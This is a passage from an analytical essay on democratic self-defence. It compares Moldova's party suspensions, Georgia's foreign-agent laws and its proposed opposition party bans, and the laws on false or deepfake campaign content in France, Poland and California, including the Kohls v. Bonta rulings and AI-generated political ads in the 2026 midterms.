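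The European Court of Human Rights obtained the Moldovan case file and found no evidence of this. The electoral commission had given Patria 15 minutes' notice of its meeting instead of the required 12 hours. The Moldovan courts had ignored the party's best arguments, such as that eleven cars cited as undeclared spending had been bought before the party existed. The Court accepted that a state may disqualify a party for using foreign or undeclared money. It found a violation because Moldova had not proved its case, had not protected the party against arbitrary treatment, and had not given adequate reasons.

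| | Patria, 2014 | Heart of Moldova, 2025 | Moldova Mare, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | A police letter, apparently with no documents attached | An intelligence report of about €1.2 million from Șor's organisation, with material from prosecutors, anti-corruption investigators and the electoral commission | Allegations from several police and intelligence agencies, following a rival's complaint |
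| Reasoning | Courts accepted the police account and left the party's main arguments unanswered | The Supreme Court explained why plausible suspicion was enough | Courts published reasons for rejecting the appeal |
| Time | Three days from the letter to the final ruling | Eight days from the ministry's request to the final ruling | Two days from removal to the final ruling, on polling day |
| Effect on voters | They lost the whole party, with the final ruling the day before the vote | They could still vote for the bloc, without 26 of the party's candidates | Their votes for the party were invalid |

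The case against Heart of Moldova was better supported than the case against Patria, and the judges explained their decision. But the Supreme Court trusted the intelligence service's figure partly because the law authorises the service to supply such information. That is a poor reason, since the police who wrote the Patria letter were also a lawful authority.

The Supreme Court also reasoned that a temporary measure requires only plausible evidence, not proof beyond doubt. This is a sensible standard for freezing a bank account, which a court can later unfreeze. But a suspension that covers polling day needs stronger evidence, because the party misses the election even if a court later lifts the suspension.

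Moldova Mare's removal resembles the Patria case more closely, mainly because the party had so little time to defend itself. ODIHR concluded that both removals in 2025 limited the right to an effective remedy. Unlike Georgescu, the parties could rely on the right to free elections if they complained to the European Court of Human Rights, and Moldova Mare would probably have the stronger procedural argument.

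### The court cases of 2026

On 30 June 2026 the Constitutional Court rejected challenges by Heart of Moldova, Moldova Mare and one of the Victory Bloc parties to the suspension rules, as Benea reports in *Curtea Constituțională de la Chișinău dă undă verde pentru suspendarea rapidă a partidelor*. The law generally forbids restricting a party during a campaign, except for serious violations that it lists, according to Moldpres' *Constitutional Court rejects complaints from parties linked to former Shor party*.

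Vlah told the Council of Europe that an inconvenient party could now be excluded on suspicion alone (Tribuna's *Irina Vlah* (2026)). She had already complained that her party had been suspended for eight months without a judgment, although the law allows two (Tribuna's *Irina Vlah, cu adresare oficială către Consiliul Europei* (2026)). She has a stake in the case, but the delay is real, as the Court of Appeal did not decide the main case until 4 August 2026. It then imposed a 12-month restriction, counted from September 2025 and ending on 25 September 2026 (PRO TV Chișinău's *Curtea de Apel a decis* (2026)).

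On 30 October the Supreme Court upheld the findings against both parties but shortened their penalties to four months for Moldova Mare and three months and 20 days for Heart of Moldova. Galusca (2026), in *CSJ a redus perioada de limitare a activității partidelor „Inima Moldovei”*, notes that Heart of Moldova's new term ran from 4 August. The new term therefore ended in late November, two months later than the penalty it replaced, and the party was restricted for 14 months in all.

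These final rulings make it more likely that the suspicions of September 2025 were well founded, but they do not make the earlier procedure fair, because they came more than a year after voters needed them.

### Closed channels and blocked websites

During a state of emergency in 2022 and 2023, the authorities suspended the licences of 12 broadcasters allegedly connected to Șor or another fugitive businessman, Vladimir Plahotniuc, citing security and disinformation. Parliament then gave a council set up to promote investment projects the power to suspend licences without a court's approval. The council extended the suspensions and closed two more broadcasters in 2024. In 2025 it suspended TVC21 for 60 days over doubts about who owned it. ODIHR's monitoring later found that TVC21 covered the Patriotic Bloc mainly in a positive or neutral tone.

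The European Court of Human Rights had accepted an earlier closure in *NIT S.R.L. v. the Republic of Moldova* (2022), finding no violation of freedom of expression. Moldova's media regulator revoked the television channel NIT's licence in 2012 because its news favoured the Communist opposition and harshly criticised the government (Voorhoof, 2022). The regulator's independence had legal safeguards, domestic courts could review its decision, and the European Court saw no political motive. NIT could also broadcast by other means and reapply for a licence after a year. The dissenting judges, quoted by Lexploria, thought a broadcaster should normally be able to seek prompt review and a stay before losing its licence.

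*NIT* gives the recent suspensions only limited support. An investment council is not an independent media regulator, and ODIHR considers the lack of prior judicial oversight contrary to international standards. Suspended broadcasters are also less able to use other channels now. When some moved online, the Security and Intelligence Service blocked websites too, ordering blocks on more than 85 in the first nine months of 2025, including 35 during the campaign and 22 on the day before the vote.

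Most of the orders concerned web addresses used by MD24, an online channel linked to Șor, or by HaiTV, a streaming platform that carries MD24 and Russian channels. There was a serious case against MD24, and the EU had sanctioned one of its main presenters in July. But the service issuing the orders does not publish its decisions or a full list of blocked sites, so outsiders cannot check whether it also blocked ordinary criticism. Since October 2025, its legal remit has expressly included "hostile propaganda or disinformation campaigns" that may undermine the constitutional order, which gives it more room to judge political content.

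### The result and the charge of selective enforcement

PAS won 50.2 percent of the vote and 55 of the 101 seats. The Patriotic Bloc came second with 24.2 percent and 26 seats. International observers said the election was competitive and offered a clear choice, although foreign interference, illicit money and disinformation had marred it. ENEMO (2025), a network of election-monitoring groups, also described a highly polarised contest with persistent disinformation.

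Opposition politicians accused the government of using the fight against disinformation to discredit them. ODIHR found that the electoral commission often split along party lines on contentious questions. The president and the parliamentary majority had nominated six of its nine members. Jillian Stirk, who led ODIHR's mission, said political divisions were "reflected at times in the election authorities' decision making" in a statement published by the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly (PACE).

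The electoral commission also cut the number of polling stations for voters from Transnistria, a breakaway region backed by Russia, from 30 in 2024 to 12, and the number of ballots from 90,000 to 23,500. The authorities cited past turnout, security and vote-buying. Two of the stations ran out of ballots on polling day.

According to the Venice Commission's opinion, the government argued that Russian interference became far more aggressive after the invasion of Ukraine and that the 2024 votes had exposed weaknesses in the law. This explains why Moldova needed stronger powers, but does not show whether it used them evenly. Other facts count against a general purge. The electoral commission warned a PAS minister for misusing public resources, the courts put Moldova Mare on the ballot before the electoral commission removed it, and the rest of the Patriotic Bloc was free to compete.

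Democracy at Home was treated very differently. It won six seats after declaring campaign spending of only €10,474. After PAS filed a complaint on polling day, the commission found that a coordinated network of inauthentic TikTok accounts had supported the party. It also found that George Simion, the runner-up in Romania's rerun election, had taken part in the party's campaign, which Moldovan law forbids. The commission thought the violations justified removing the party, but voting was over, so it left the decision to the Constitutional Court. The court confirmed all six seats, but the party lost public funding for up to two years.

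The financial penalty on Democracy at Home was a proportionate response to undeclared online support, and it preserved the voters' choice. But this outcome depended partly on timing. If PAS had complained a few days earlier, the commission might have removed the party and invalidated its votes, as it did with Moldova Mare.

### Which measures worked

As with annulment, measures against illegal money are easier to justify than measures against speech, but some of Moldova's had more than one target.

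| Measure | Decision-maker and legal basis | Main target |
|---|---|---|
| Searches and arrests over vote-buying, 2025 | Police, prosecutors and courts, under criminal law | Illegal money |
| Șor party ban, 2023 | Constitutional Court, under the constitution | A party judged to threaten the constitutional order |
| Victory Bloc suspensions, August 2025 | Court of Appeal, under the party law as amended by Law 100/2025 | Alleged successors to the Șor party |
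| Removal of Heart of Moldova and Moldova Mare, September 2025 | Electoral commission and courts, under party and electoral law | Alleged illegal money, at the expense of candidates and voters |
| Broadcaster suspensions, from 2022 | Emergency authorities, then the investment council | Speech and hidden ownership |
| Website blocks, from 2024 | Security and Intelligence Service, under its own statute | Speech |
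| Democracy at Home's loss of funding, October 2025 | Electoral commission, upheld by the Supreme Court | Undeclared and foreign support |

The evidence of success is strongest for the police work. ODIHR says it helped deter vote-buying, and many people told its observers that the tougher penalties did too. This evidence is mostly informed opinion, because nobody knows how many votes the network bought in 2025 or would have bought without the arrests.

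The measures against online content achieved less. State agencies sent platforms about 1,000 removal requests, and the platforms did not act on most of them. The agencies had no agreed definition of disinformation or coordinated inauthentic behaviour and did not publish their reasons, so it is hard to tell whether the platforms were negligent or the requests were poor. ODIHR still found extensive disinformation at the end of the campaign.

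The late removals probably did little to protect the election. By 26 September the campaign was ending, and most of the illegal money, if there was any, had presumably been spent. The Patriotic Bloc could still win votes from Heart of Moldova's supporters. PAS's victory does not show that the removals were necessary, and there is no good evidence that they gave PAS its majority.

ODIHR recommends that Moldova impose irreversible penalties only when there is time for an effective appeal, or suspend them until the appeal is over. Under this rule, some parties might win seats with illegal money before a court could act. Moldova could still prosecute the people responsible, withdraw public funding, and have the Constitutional Court examine the violations before it confirms the seats.

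## Defensive laws used against the opposition: Georgia

Moldova left its main opposition bloc on the ballot, but Georgia's ruling party, Georgian Dream, has asked the Constitutional Court to ban five opposition parties, including its main rivals. It says it is defending the constitutional order and the country's independence and territorial integrity, and Moldova's constitution lists similar grounds for banning a party. Critics of militant democracy have long warned that governments would use its tools against their competitors, as Georgian Dream is doing.

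### Two laws on foreign influence

Georgian Dream, founded by the billionaire Bidzina Ivanishvili, has governed since 2012. In March 2023 mass protests forced it to withdraw a bill on foreign influence. It passed a very similar law in May 2024, overriding the president's veto. The law required non-governmental organisations and media outlets that got more than a fifth of their income from abroad to register as "pursuing the interests of a foreign power". Perry World House's *Democracy in Eastern Europe* says the law mimicked the one Russia uses against civil society and opposition figures.

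Official results gave Georgian Dream about 54 percent in the parliamentary election of 26 October 2024. Opposition parties alleged fraud and refused to recognise the outcome. The government then suspended talks on joining the EU, and weeks of protests followed.

In April 2025 parliament passed a stricter law, which Georgian Dream presented as a translation of the US Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938. The Georgian law covers individuals as well as organisations, and offenders can go to prison for up to five years.

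### The Strasbourg judgments on Russia's law

In *Ecodefence and Others v. Russia* (2022), the European Court of Human Rights considered complaints from 73 Russian organisations. Under a 2012 law, an organisation became a "foreign agent" if it received any money from abroad and engaged in "political activity", which later came to include opinion polls and petitions. It had to register, put the label on everything it published, report on its spending every three months and its activities every six, and pay for an annual audit. Omitting the label carried a fine of at least 300,000 roubles, about €7,500 when the rule took effect.

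The Strasbourg Court found that the Russian law violated freedom of association under Article 11, read in the light of freedom of expression under Article 10. The law's terms "political activity" and "foreign funding" were so vague that organisations could not foresee when it applied to them. The law also presumed that foreign money meant foreign control, and organisations could not rebut this. One group received the label after it used French embassy money for a seminar on the safety of human rights defenders, although nobody had shown that it acted for France. Russian organisations already had to publish their foreign funding every year, so the extra reports created work but gave the public little new information.

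By the time of *Kobaliya and Others v. Russia* (2024), Russia had extended its foreign-agent law to media outlets, then to individuals, and finally to anyone "under foreign influence". Media outlets had to print the required notice in type twice the size of the main text, and on some social networks it nearly used up the character limit. An environmental campaigner paid a fine for an unlabelled obituary. The authorities dissolved an election-monitoring group after penalising it over a donation of less than €3, which it could not have traced to a foreigner. People labelled foreign agents could not hold public office, support a candidate or teach minors.

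The judges found violations of Articles 10 and 11 and of the right to private life, and said the legislation "bears the hallmarks of a totalitarian regime". No evidence showed that any applicant worked for a foreign power, so the label was misleading, and forcing them to repeat it breached their right not to speak. Strasbourg Observers, a blog on the Court's case law, considers this an advance on *Ecodefence*.

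The Court was blunter about Russia's motives in the second case. In 2022 it declined to rule on whether Russia had an improper purpose, as Media Defence's *Strasbourg court finds Russia’s ‘foreign agent’ law unlawful* notes. The Court's 2024 summary, *Judgment concerning the Russian Federation*, describes the law's purpose as punishment and intimidation. But Russia lost the 2022 case even without a ruling on its purpose, so applicants can defeat such a law on its design without proving bad faith.

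These judgments leave room for transparency rules because the Court accepts transparency as a legitimate aim. *Ecodefence* also allows stricter regulation of foreign involvement in elections or in the funding of political movements. But a state may not presume that everyone with foreign money is a threat, and each duty it imposes must actually inform the public. *Kobaliya* contrasts Russia's law with the American and British registers, which require evidence that a foreign principal directs or controls the person who registers. *Bradshaw* cites *Kobaliya* but does not mention this contrast.

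Georgia's 2024 law fails that test, because it treats receiving a fifth of its income from abroad as proof of whose interests an organisation serves. The 2025 law is harder to judge. Its American wording covers people who act at the order or request of a foreign principal, or under its direction or control, which is closer to what the Strasbourg court accepts. But a hostile prosecutor could call an ordinary grant agreement a "request". ARTICLE 19's *European Court of Human Rights*, a statement by a free-expression group, names Georgia among the governments that use such laws to stifle criticism. The effect of such a law depends on the prosecutors and courts that apply it, so a text that serves as a register of lobbyists in one country can threaten charity workers in another.

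### The request to ban five parties

In October 2025 Georgian Dream announced that it would seek a ban on three opposition groups. The party's claim now before the Constitutional Court, brought by 88 of its members of parliament, names five: Unity–National Movement, Coalition for Change, Strong Georgia, the Federalist Party and Gakharia for Georgia. Najibullah reports in *Georgia Faces New Test As Court Weighs Ban On 5 Opposition Parties* that together they have won hundreds of thousands of votes.

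According to The Messenger's *Constitutional Court to Hear Case Seeking Ban on Five Opposition Parties* (2026), the claimants rely on Article 23(3) of the constitution and say that the parties used or sought violence to overthrow the constitutional order. They cite human rights abuses, attempts at violent change, the refusal to recognise elected officials, events around the 2008 war with Russia, and alleged sabotage against the state. They also point to the similar positions the parties take in elected bodies as evidence of shared unconstitutional aims.

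In November 2025, Georgian prosecutors charged eight opposition figures, including the imprisoned former president Mikheil Saakashvili, with offences such as sabotage and helping foreign powers.

The fullest account of the hearings is *Запрет пяти оппозиционных партий в Грузии* (2026), from the Russian state agency Sputnik Грузия. Most of the evidence against the National Movement concerned its years in government, which ended in 2012. The evidence against the four newer parties concerned their rejection of election results, speeches against the government and alliances with the National Movement. Georgian Dream's main complaint about these four is that they never publicly distanced themselves from the National Movement. The parties replied that Georgian law lets them protest, reject results, boycott parliament and form coalitions, and asked the judges to consider each party separately.

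As of 4 December 2026, the court had scheduled closing arguments for 15 December. According to Sputnik, the court has no deadline to rule after that, although Sputnik's October report, *В Грузии начинаются слушания по запрету пяти партий* (2026), said the court had nine months to examine the case and decide. If the claimants win, the parties will lose their registration, and their leaders and members may face limits on political activity.

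The concern about violence has some basis, since protesters tried to break into the presidential palace in Tbilisi on 4 October 2025, the day of local elections. Criminal courts can punish the people who organised or joined that attack. But Strong Georgia and Gakharia's party were standing in the elections that day. Giorgi Gakharia was also Georgian Dream's prime minister from 2019 to 2021, so it is hard to present his party as an offshoot of the National Movement. The National Movement gave up power peacefully when it lost in 2012. Abuses before then may deserve prosecution, but they are poor evidence of the sufficiently imminent risk that the European Court of Human Rights requires for a ban.

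### Telling defence from abuse

Georgian Dream's language is little help in judging its case, because governments with better reasons use the same terms.

| Term | Narrower use | Broader use |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign influence | United Kingdom: political activity that a foreign power directs | Georgia, 2024: any organisation or outlet with more than a fifth of its income from abroad |
| Sovereignty | Venice Commission: a factor for a court that is unsure of a foreign attack's effects | Russia: a reason to label independent groups as foreign agents |
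| Constitutional order | Germany: human dignity, democracy and the rule of law | Georgian claimants: also the recognition of election winners |

A chance to challenge the evidence is essential, but it doesn't separate these cases either. Sputnik reports that both sides in Georgia had unlimited time to present their positions and question each other. Georgescu and Moldova Mare had far less chance to answer the accusations against them, so judged on this point alone, Georgia looks better than Romania or Moldova.

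A hearing offers little protection, though, if the judges are not free to reject the government's case. DFWatch's *Bid to ban five opposition parties moves to full Constitutional Court* (2026) reports that the case went to the full court soon after two new judges were appointed. The court then refused a judge's own request to step aside, according to DFWatch's *Georgia’s Constitutional Court rejects recusal in opposition ban case* (2026). Transparency International Georgia's *Ivanishvili MPs’ Lawsuit Seeking to Ban Political Parties Contravenes Article 23(3)* calls the court "compliant" and objects that it took up the latest version of the claim within barely three weeks. The group openly criticizes the government, and none of this proves that the judges take instructions. But the next parliamentary election is not due until 2028, so a deadline like the one in Romania cannot explain the judges'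 haste.

The unequal treatment is easier to see. In 2025 Georgian courts jailed several opposition leaders for refusing to testify before a parliamentary inquiry into the National Movement's years in power. JAMnews' *Billionaire Ivanishvili won't testify in Georgia opposition ban case* (2026) reports that Ivanishvili will not testify in the case that members of his own party brought, though the legal duties to testify may differ. PoliticsGeo's *Targeted Disruption* argues that Georgian Dream cooperated openly with Russian-linked actors in 2024. An even-handed inquiry into threats to Georgia's independence would examine that allegation too. In Moldova, the electoral commission did warn a minister from the governing party.

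Georgian Dream's request is also far broader than Moldova's measures. Moldova acted on specific allegations of illegal money, while the Georgian claim relies partly on normal opposition conduct, such as calling the government illegitimate and forming alliances against it. A ban would still leave dozens of registered parties in Georgia, but few with a realistic chance of defeating the government.

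The main accusations do not depend on an online influence operation, but a government that wanted to add such an operation to its case could probably find one, because fake accounts appear in many contested elections.

### The trap and the US midterms

In *Foreign Interference and the Democratic Self-Defense Trap*, John-Hopkins and Patterson (2026) ask how states can protect elections from real foreign interference without letting incumbents exploit claims of interference to undermine voting rights. Writing in the online journal Just Security shortly before the November 2026 midterm elections, they present Europe's recent experience as an urgent warning to American institutions.

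The warning was clearly aimed at President Donald Trump, who said in a televised address in July that American election systems were vulnerable to foreign attack and alleged that China had tried to influence the 2020 election. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?* points out that Trump gave no evidence of any disruption and that his administration had scaled back its work against foreign disinformation. Just Security's *The Trump Administration’s Strategy for Reshaping Elections* warns that such claims could become a pretext for emergency control over elections. Protect Democracy's *Foreign interference in American elections, explained* treats the federal government as a more acute threat to the midterms than foreign states.

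Protect Democracy is an advocacy group, and its fear of an emergency is not evidence of one. The concern about lost expertise is better supported. Just Security also reported that the director of national intelligence was dismantling the last government unit that tracked foreign interference in American elections and society. When a government raises an alarm while closing the offices best placed to check it, outsiders must assess the claim with less information.

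American presidents have fewer of the powers discussed here. They cannot ban a party or annul an election, and the states run the voting. When the Justice Department wanted California to set aside 20,000 postal ballots from alleged non-citizens, it had to ask a federal judge, who refused. That dispute was about voter eligibility, not foreign interference, but it shows why the accuser should not also control the remedy.

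### Powers that outlast their authors

Defenders of militant democracy reply that abuse by a captured state is no reason for a sound one to give up its defensive laws. Russia invoked the American foreign-agents law in Strasbourg, but repealing that law would not have protected any Russian organisation. A government that controls parliament can give itself the powers it wants through legislation, as Georgian Dream did in 2024 and 2025. If sound states repealed every law that an autocrat might copy, they would also lose their laws against corruption and tax evasion.

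This reply is convincing as a comparison between countries, but weaker when a new party takes power in the same country. Georgia's constitution has provided for party bans since 1995, seventeen years before Georgian Dream took office. Introducing new laws is politically risky, and the protests of 2023 made the party retreat for a year. A government that uses an inherited power avoids much of that risk, because it can say that it is only applying a constitution its opponents also accepted.

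Germany now faces a version of this problem. Saxony-Anhalt's domestic intelligence agency, which classified the AfD's state branch as extremist, is a department of the state's interior ministry and so now answers to Ulrich Siegmund's AfD government. Siegmund still cannot ban a rival party, because only the Federal Constitutional Court can do that. In December 2024 the federal parliament wrote the Court's size and its judges' single twelve-year terms into the constitution, so that a simple majority could not change them. But the rule requiring a two-thirds majority to elect judges remains in ordinary law, so a simple majority could still change it.

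A healthy democracy can therefore keep defensive powers, but it should place the most serious ones where a new government cannot quickly take them over, and define them narrowly enough to limit later judges. The unpublished website blocks ordered by Moldova's security service meet these standards poorly. Romania's power to exclude candidates over their statements belongs to a court, but the grounds are so vague that future judges could apply them to almost anyone. A rule that campaigns must publish their spending would do less damage if it were abused. No design is completely safe, since prosecutors under political control can abuse ordinary criminal law too.

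States also cannot rely on the European Court of Human Rights to restrain a later government. In December 2021 the court told Russia to suspend the dissolution of International Memorial, a human rights group, while it considered the *Ecodefence* case. Russia's Supreme Court refused, and the authorities struck the group off the register in April 2022, two months before the *Ecodefence* judgment.

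## Laws against false or synthetic campaign content: France, Poland and California

Annulments, party bans and exclusions take options away from voters. A law on campaign content can be milder, because a judge can stop one message and leave every candidate on the ballot. But it burdens free expression, because somebody has to decide which messages are false or deceptive, usually within days and during a campaign. France, Poland and California have passed such laws, under very different constitutional rules on political speech.

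### France's 48-hour orders

President Emmanuel Macron announced a law against the manipulation of information in January 2018. The Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de loi relative à la lutte contre la manipulation de l’information* (2018) records that the Senate rejected the bill. The Assemblée, the lower house, could overrule the Senate and passed the bill that November.

France's *LOI n° 2018-1202 du 22 décembre 2018* (JORF, 2018) applies from three months before the month of a national election until voting ends. During that period, a prosecutor, a candidate, a party or anyone else with a legal interest can ask a Paris judge to stop a false or misleading factual claim from spreading online. The judge has 48 hours to decide. The claim must be likely to distort the vote, and its spread must be deliberate, massive, and artificial or automated, for example through bots or paid promotion.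 If these conditions are met, the judge may order any necessary and proportionate measure, such as removing a post. A separate provision requires platforms to disclose who pays to promote content on public issues before an election, and breaching it carries a penalty of a year in prison.

France's Constitutional Council upheld the law in December 2018 but read it narrowly. A judge may act only if the claim is manifestly false or misleading and the risk to the vote is also manifest. The Council excluded opinions, parodies, partial inaccuracies and simple exaggerations, so the law covers only factual claims that can be objectively disproved.

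These limits protect ordinary campaigning well, but the law therefore works best against crude lies, which voters are the most likely to see through. A plausible lie that takes a week to disprove cannot be shown to be manifestly false within 48 hours.

The best-known test came before the European elections of May 2019. On 1 May the interior minister, Christophe Castaner, tweeted that demonstrators had attacked the Pitié-Salpêtrière hospital in Paris and assaulted its staff. Videos soon suggested that the people who entered the grounds had been trying to escape the police. Two Communist politicians, Marie-Pierre Vieu and Pierre Ouzoulias, asked the Paris court to order Twitter to remove the tweet.

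The court refused on 17 May. It found that Castaner had exaggerated real events, so his claim was not manifestly false. Nobody had shown that bots or paid promotion had spread the tweet. Critics had also contradicted him immediately, which left voters free to make up their own minds.

The ruling followed the Council's conditions closely, and it also exposed a gap in the law. A minister with a large following doesn't need bots, so a law limited to artificial spreading leaves out the speakers best placed to mislead people. Leaving them out may be the right choice in a democracy, because otherwise judges would be correcting politicians during a campaign.

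The ruling is the main guide to how judges may apply the law in the next presidential campaign. The first round is due in April 2027, so the three-month period begins on 1 January.

The French procedure would have done little about Georgescu's TikTok campaign in Romania, because a French judge would have needed a specific false claim to act on.

### Poland's 24-hour hearings

Poland's procedure is older and much broader. A candidate who believes that campaign material contains untrue information can ask a court to ban it, and the court must decide within 24 hours. The loser then has 24 hours to appeal. Judges can also order a correction, an apology or a payment to charity. The candidate does not have to show that the falsehood was deliberate or widespread, so a single leaflet is enough. The academic article *Summary judicial proceedings as a measure for electoral disinformation* reports that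 candidates have used the procedure successfully against material online and offline, although studies of electoral disinformation rarely mention it.

*Violation of the right to freedom of expression* describes how Zenon Brzeziński and another person issued a brochure criticising local officials while he was standing for a municipal council in October 2006. A court found that the brochure contained untrue information, banned its further distribution, and ordered Brzeziński to publish a correction and an apology and to pay money to a charity.

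In *Brzeziński v. Poland* (2019), three judges of the European Court of Human Rights unanimously found a violation of freedom of expression. The Polish courts had treated Brzeziński's comments in an election brochure as lies from the outset and required him to prove they were true. They had not asked whether some were opinions, or whether he had a reasonable factual basis for them. According to *Conviction for comments in an election campaign brochure*, the Court also gave weight to the setting, a debate on matters important to the local community. It considered his language acceptable by the standards of local politics. The combined penalties could also discourage other candidates from speaking.

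A three-judge committee could decide the case because the law was already settled. Ó Fathaigh (2019), in *Case Law, Strasbourg*, points to a "total absence" of free-expression principles in the Polish rulings and to two earlier violations under the same procedure, the first in *Kwiecień v. Poland* (2007).

Brzeziński applied to the European Court of Human Rights in October 2007. The Court ruled in his favour in July 2019 and awarded him €9,700 in damages, but this was almost thirteen years after the election, too late to help his candidacy.

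Appeals within Poland are faster, but people may have too little time to make them. Lexploria summarises the case of a woman who lost a hearing over a leaflet in a 2013 local referendum campaign, under a similar 24-hour rule. The court announced its decision at about 1.55 p.m. on a Friday. She said that its office stopped accepting documents at 2.30 and was closed the next day, which left her about half an hour to write her appeal.

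The European Court of Human Rights has not condemned the 24-hour procedure itself. In *Staniszewski v. Poland* (2021), it upheld a ruling against the editor of a free village newsletter who had published untrue statements about a mayoral candidate in 2014. It found that the domestic courts had fairly balanced the competing interests. The judges accepted that states need effective ways to protect elections from false information and candidates from damage to their reputations, according to lawpluralism.unimib.it's *Staniszewski v. Poland*.

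The two cases differ in the quality of the reasoning, and a 24-hour deadline makes good reasoning harder. A judge can check in a day whether a candidate has a criminal record, but needs longer to decide whether "the mayor wastes public money" is a factual claim, and longer still to examine the relevant accounts. A safer version of the Polish law would let judges rule within a day only on claims that a document or public record can disprove, and leave the rest to ordinary proceedings after the vote.

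### California's two laws

On 26 July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name Mr Reagan, posted a mock campaign advertisement for Kamala Harris in which an AI copy of her voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Kohls had labelled the video as parody, according to *Kohls v. Bonta*, a page by his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute. Elon Musk reposted it on X. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, replied that manipulating a voice in this way "should be illegal", according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*. Newsom signed two laws on election deepfakes on 17 September, and Kohls sued the same day.

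One of them, AB 2839, applied to people who posted deepfakes. It covered fake audio or video of a candidate doing or saying something they hadn't, if a reasonable person would take it for authentic and it was reasonably likely to harm the candidate's reputation or chances of winning. It also covered fakes about election officials or voting equipment that could undermine confidence in the result. Anyone who received the material could sue for damages. Candidates could post fakes of themselves and satirists could post parodies, but only with a prescribed label. The other law, AB 2655, required large platforms to take down or label deceptive election content that users reported.

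Judge John Mendez blocked most of AB 2839 on 2 October 2024, fifteen days after it took effect and about a month before the presidential election. The Associated Press (2024) quoted him calling the law "a hammer instead of a scalpel". Unlike Brzeziński's victory in Strasbourg, the decision came early enough to affect the campaign.

### Why the judge struck down AB 2839

The US District Court for the Eastern District of California issued the final ruling, *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), on 29 August 2025. The First Amendment protects even many deliberate lies, in keeping with the American preference for letting voters judge political speech. AB 2839 singled out speech about candidates and elections, so Judge Mendez applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding test in American constitutional law. It requires a state to have a compelling reason for a restriction and to choose the least restrictive way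 to achieve its aim.

Mendez accepted that California had a compelling reason for the law. Deepfakes can deceive voters, and the state cited robocalls before the 2024 New Hampshire primary in which a voice that sounded like President Joe Biden's urged people not to vote. But he found that the law restricted far more speech than it needed to.

It was also one-sided, banning a fake video that made a candidate look corrupt but not one that made the same candidate look heroic. Mendez wrote that the law allowed almost anyone to "act as a censorship czar", because any recipient of a video could sue over harm that was merely likely, even if the defendant had only reposted it. Defamation law, by contrast, lets injured people sue over harm they have suffered.

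He also found the law too vague, because people could not tell in advance what would harm a candidate. For example, a fake video of a politician demanding open borders might please her supporters and repel other voters. At the hearing, California's lawyer took no position on whether the law covered the Harris video that had started the case.

California argued that parody was safe from the law because nobody would mistake it for a real recording. But the state had earlier told the court that a voter could have believed the Harris video was real. The safe course for a satirist was therefore to add the label, and Mendez concluded that a compulsory label "would kill the joke". The label had to be at least as large as the largest other text on the screen, and in many videos it would have filled the whole screen.

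Mendez refused to save the label requirement by removing the size rule. On its own, the requirement would have made satirists label their work while more harmful fakes needed no label. His ruling leaves open whether a state could require a modest label on all realistic election fakes. Such a law would still face strict scrutiny, because Mendez held that even a pure transparency rule must pass that test if it forces people to say something.

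The ruling is persuasive about satire and vagueness. A legislature could fix the law's one-sidedness by covering flattering fakes too, and could drop the requirement of likely harm. The ruling is less persuasive about alternatives to censorship. Mendez relied on evidence from the plaintiffs' expert that Community Notes, X's crowd-written corrections, and the chatbot Grok were already flagging false content at scale. The state's expert had warned that deepfakes spread too quickly for governments to counter. Both experts can be right, and neither tool guarantees a correction before the polls close.

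Mendez also suggested narrower laws that might survive. A state could ban false statements about when, where or how to vote, allow only candidates actually harmed by unprotected false speech to sue, or target falsehoods that intimidate voters. Such a law might cover the Biden robocalls but not most fabricated scandals, whose victims would have to rely on defamation or privacy claims.

The injunction protects only the plaintiffs: Kohls, the satirical website The Babylon Bee and Kelly Chang Rickert. California could in theory enforce AB 2839 against someone else, who would cite this ruling in defence.

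### Platform liability and the appeals

AB 2655, by contrast, failed because Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act of 1996 overrode it. Section 230 generally stops states from treating online platforms as the publishers of what their users post. Mendez ruled from the bench on 5 August 2025, and the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) put his ruling into effect. The Daily Journal's *Federal judge strikes down California deepfake law* (2025) reports that he found no part of AB 2655 he could save.

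This ruling was based on Section 230, not on free speech. Congress could amend Section 230 to allow states to pass such laws, although the First Amendment objections would remain.

California appealed on 19 September 2025 and asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to reinstate AB 2655. X's law firm, Cahill (2026), counted eleven outside briefs supporting the challengers. MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law* describes a separate brief in which Kohls, The Babylon Bee, the video platform Rumble and others argue that AB 2655 also violates the First Amendment. Both sides had filed their main arguments by March 2026, and the appeal still appears to be undecided.

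Hawaii's Act 191 banned recklessly distributing deceptive media that risked harming a candidate or changing how people voted, unless the media carried a disclaimer. In January 2026, Judge Shanlyn Park held the law unconstitutional in *Babylon Bee v. Lopez* (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down*, 2026). Like Mendez, she found that it discriminated by content and speaker (The Washington Times, 2026). In *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, Calvert (2026) welcomes the ruling as a victory for satire over an overly broad law.

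Minnesota's 2023 deepfake law is still in force. It bans realistic deepfakes of real people that are made without their consent and shared to affect an election, according to States United's *Kohls v. Ellison*. The ban applies for 90 days before a party's nominating convention and during the voting period, FindLaw reports. Kohls and a state legislator, Mary Franson, asked for a preliminary injunction against the law. A lower court refused, and the Eighth Circuit upheld that refusal in February 2026, according to MLex's *Minn. legislator, content creator fail to win deepfake law injunction appeal* (2026). The appeal judges decided only that the lower court had acted within its discretion, so their decision does not establish that the law is constitutional. The challengers then asked the full court to rehear the case (Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, *Just the News*, 2026).

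### AI advertising in the 2026 midterms

Dale Leal (2026), in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, points out that the United States had no federal rules on AI in political advertising, which left campaigns largely free to experiment in 2026. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, reports that the $187 million was more than 3,000 times the figure for the 2024 elections. That implies campaigns spent less than about $63,000 on such ads in 2024, so the multiple mainly shows how recently they started. Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90 percent of the ads.

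*Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that an earlier count by the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, found 220 ads made at least partly with AI. That comes to an average of more than $600,000 per ad, so most were not cheap experiments.

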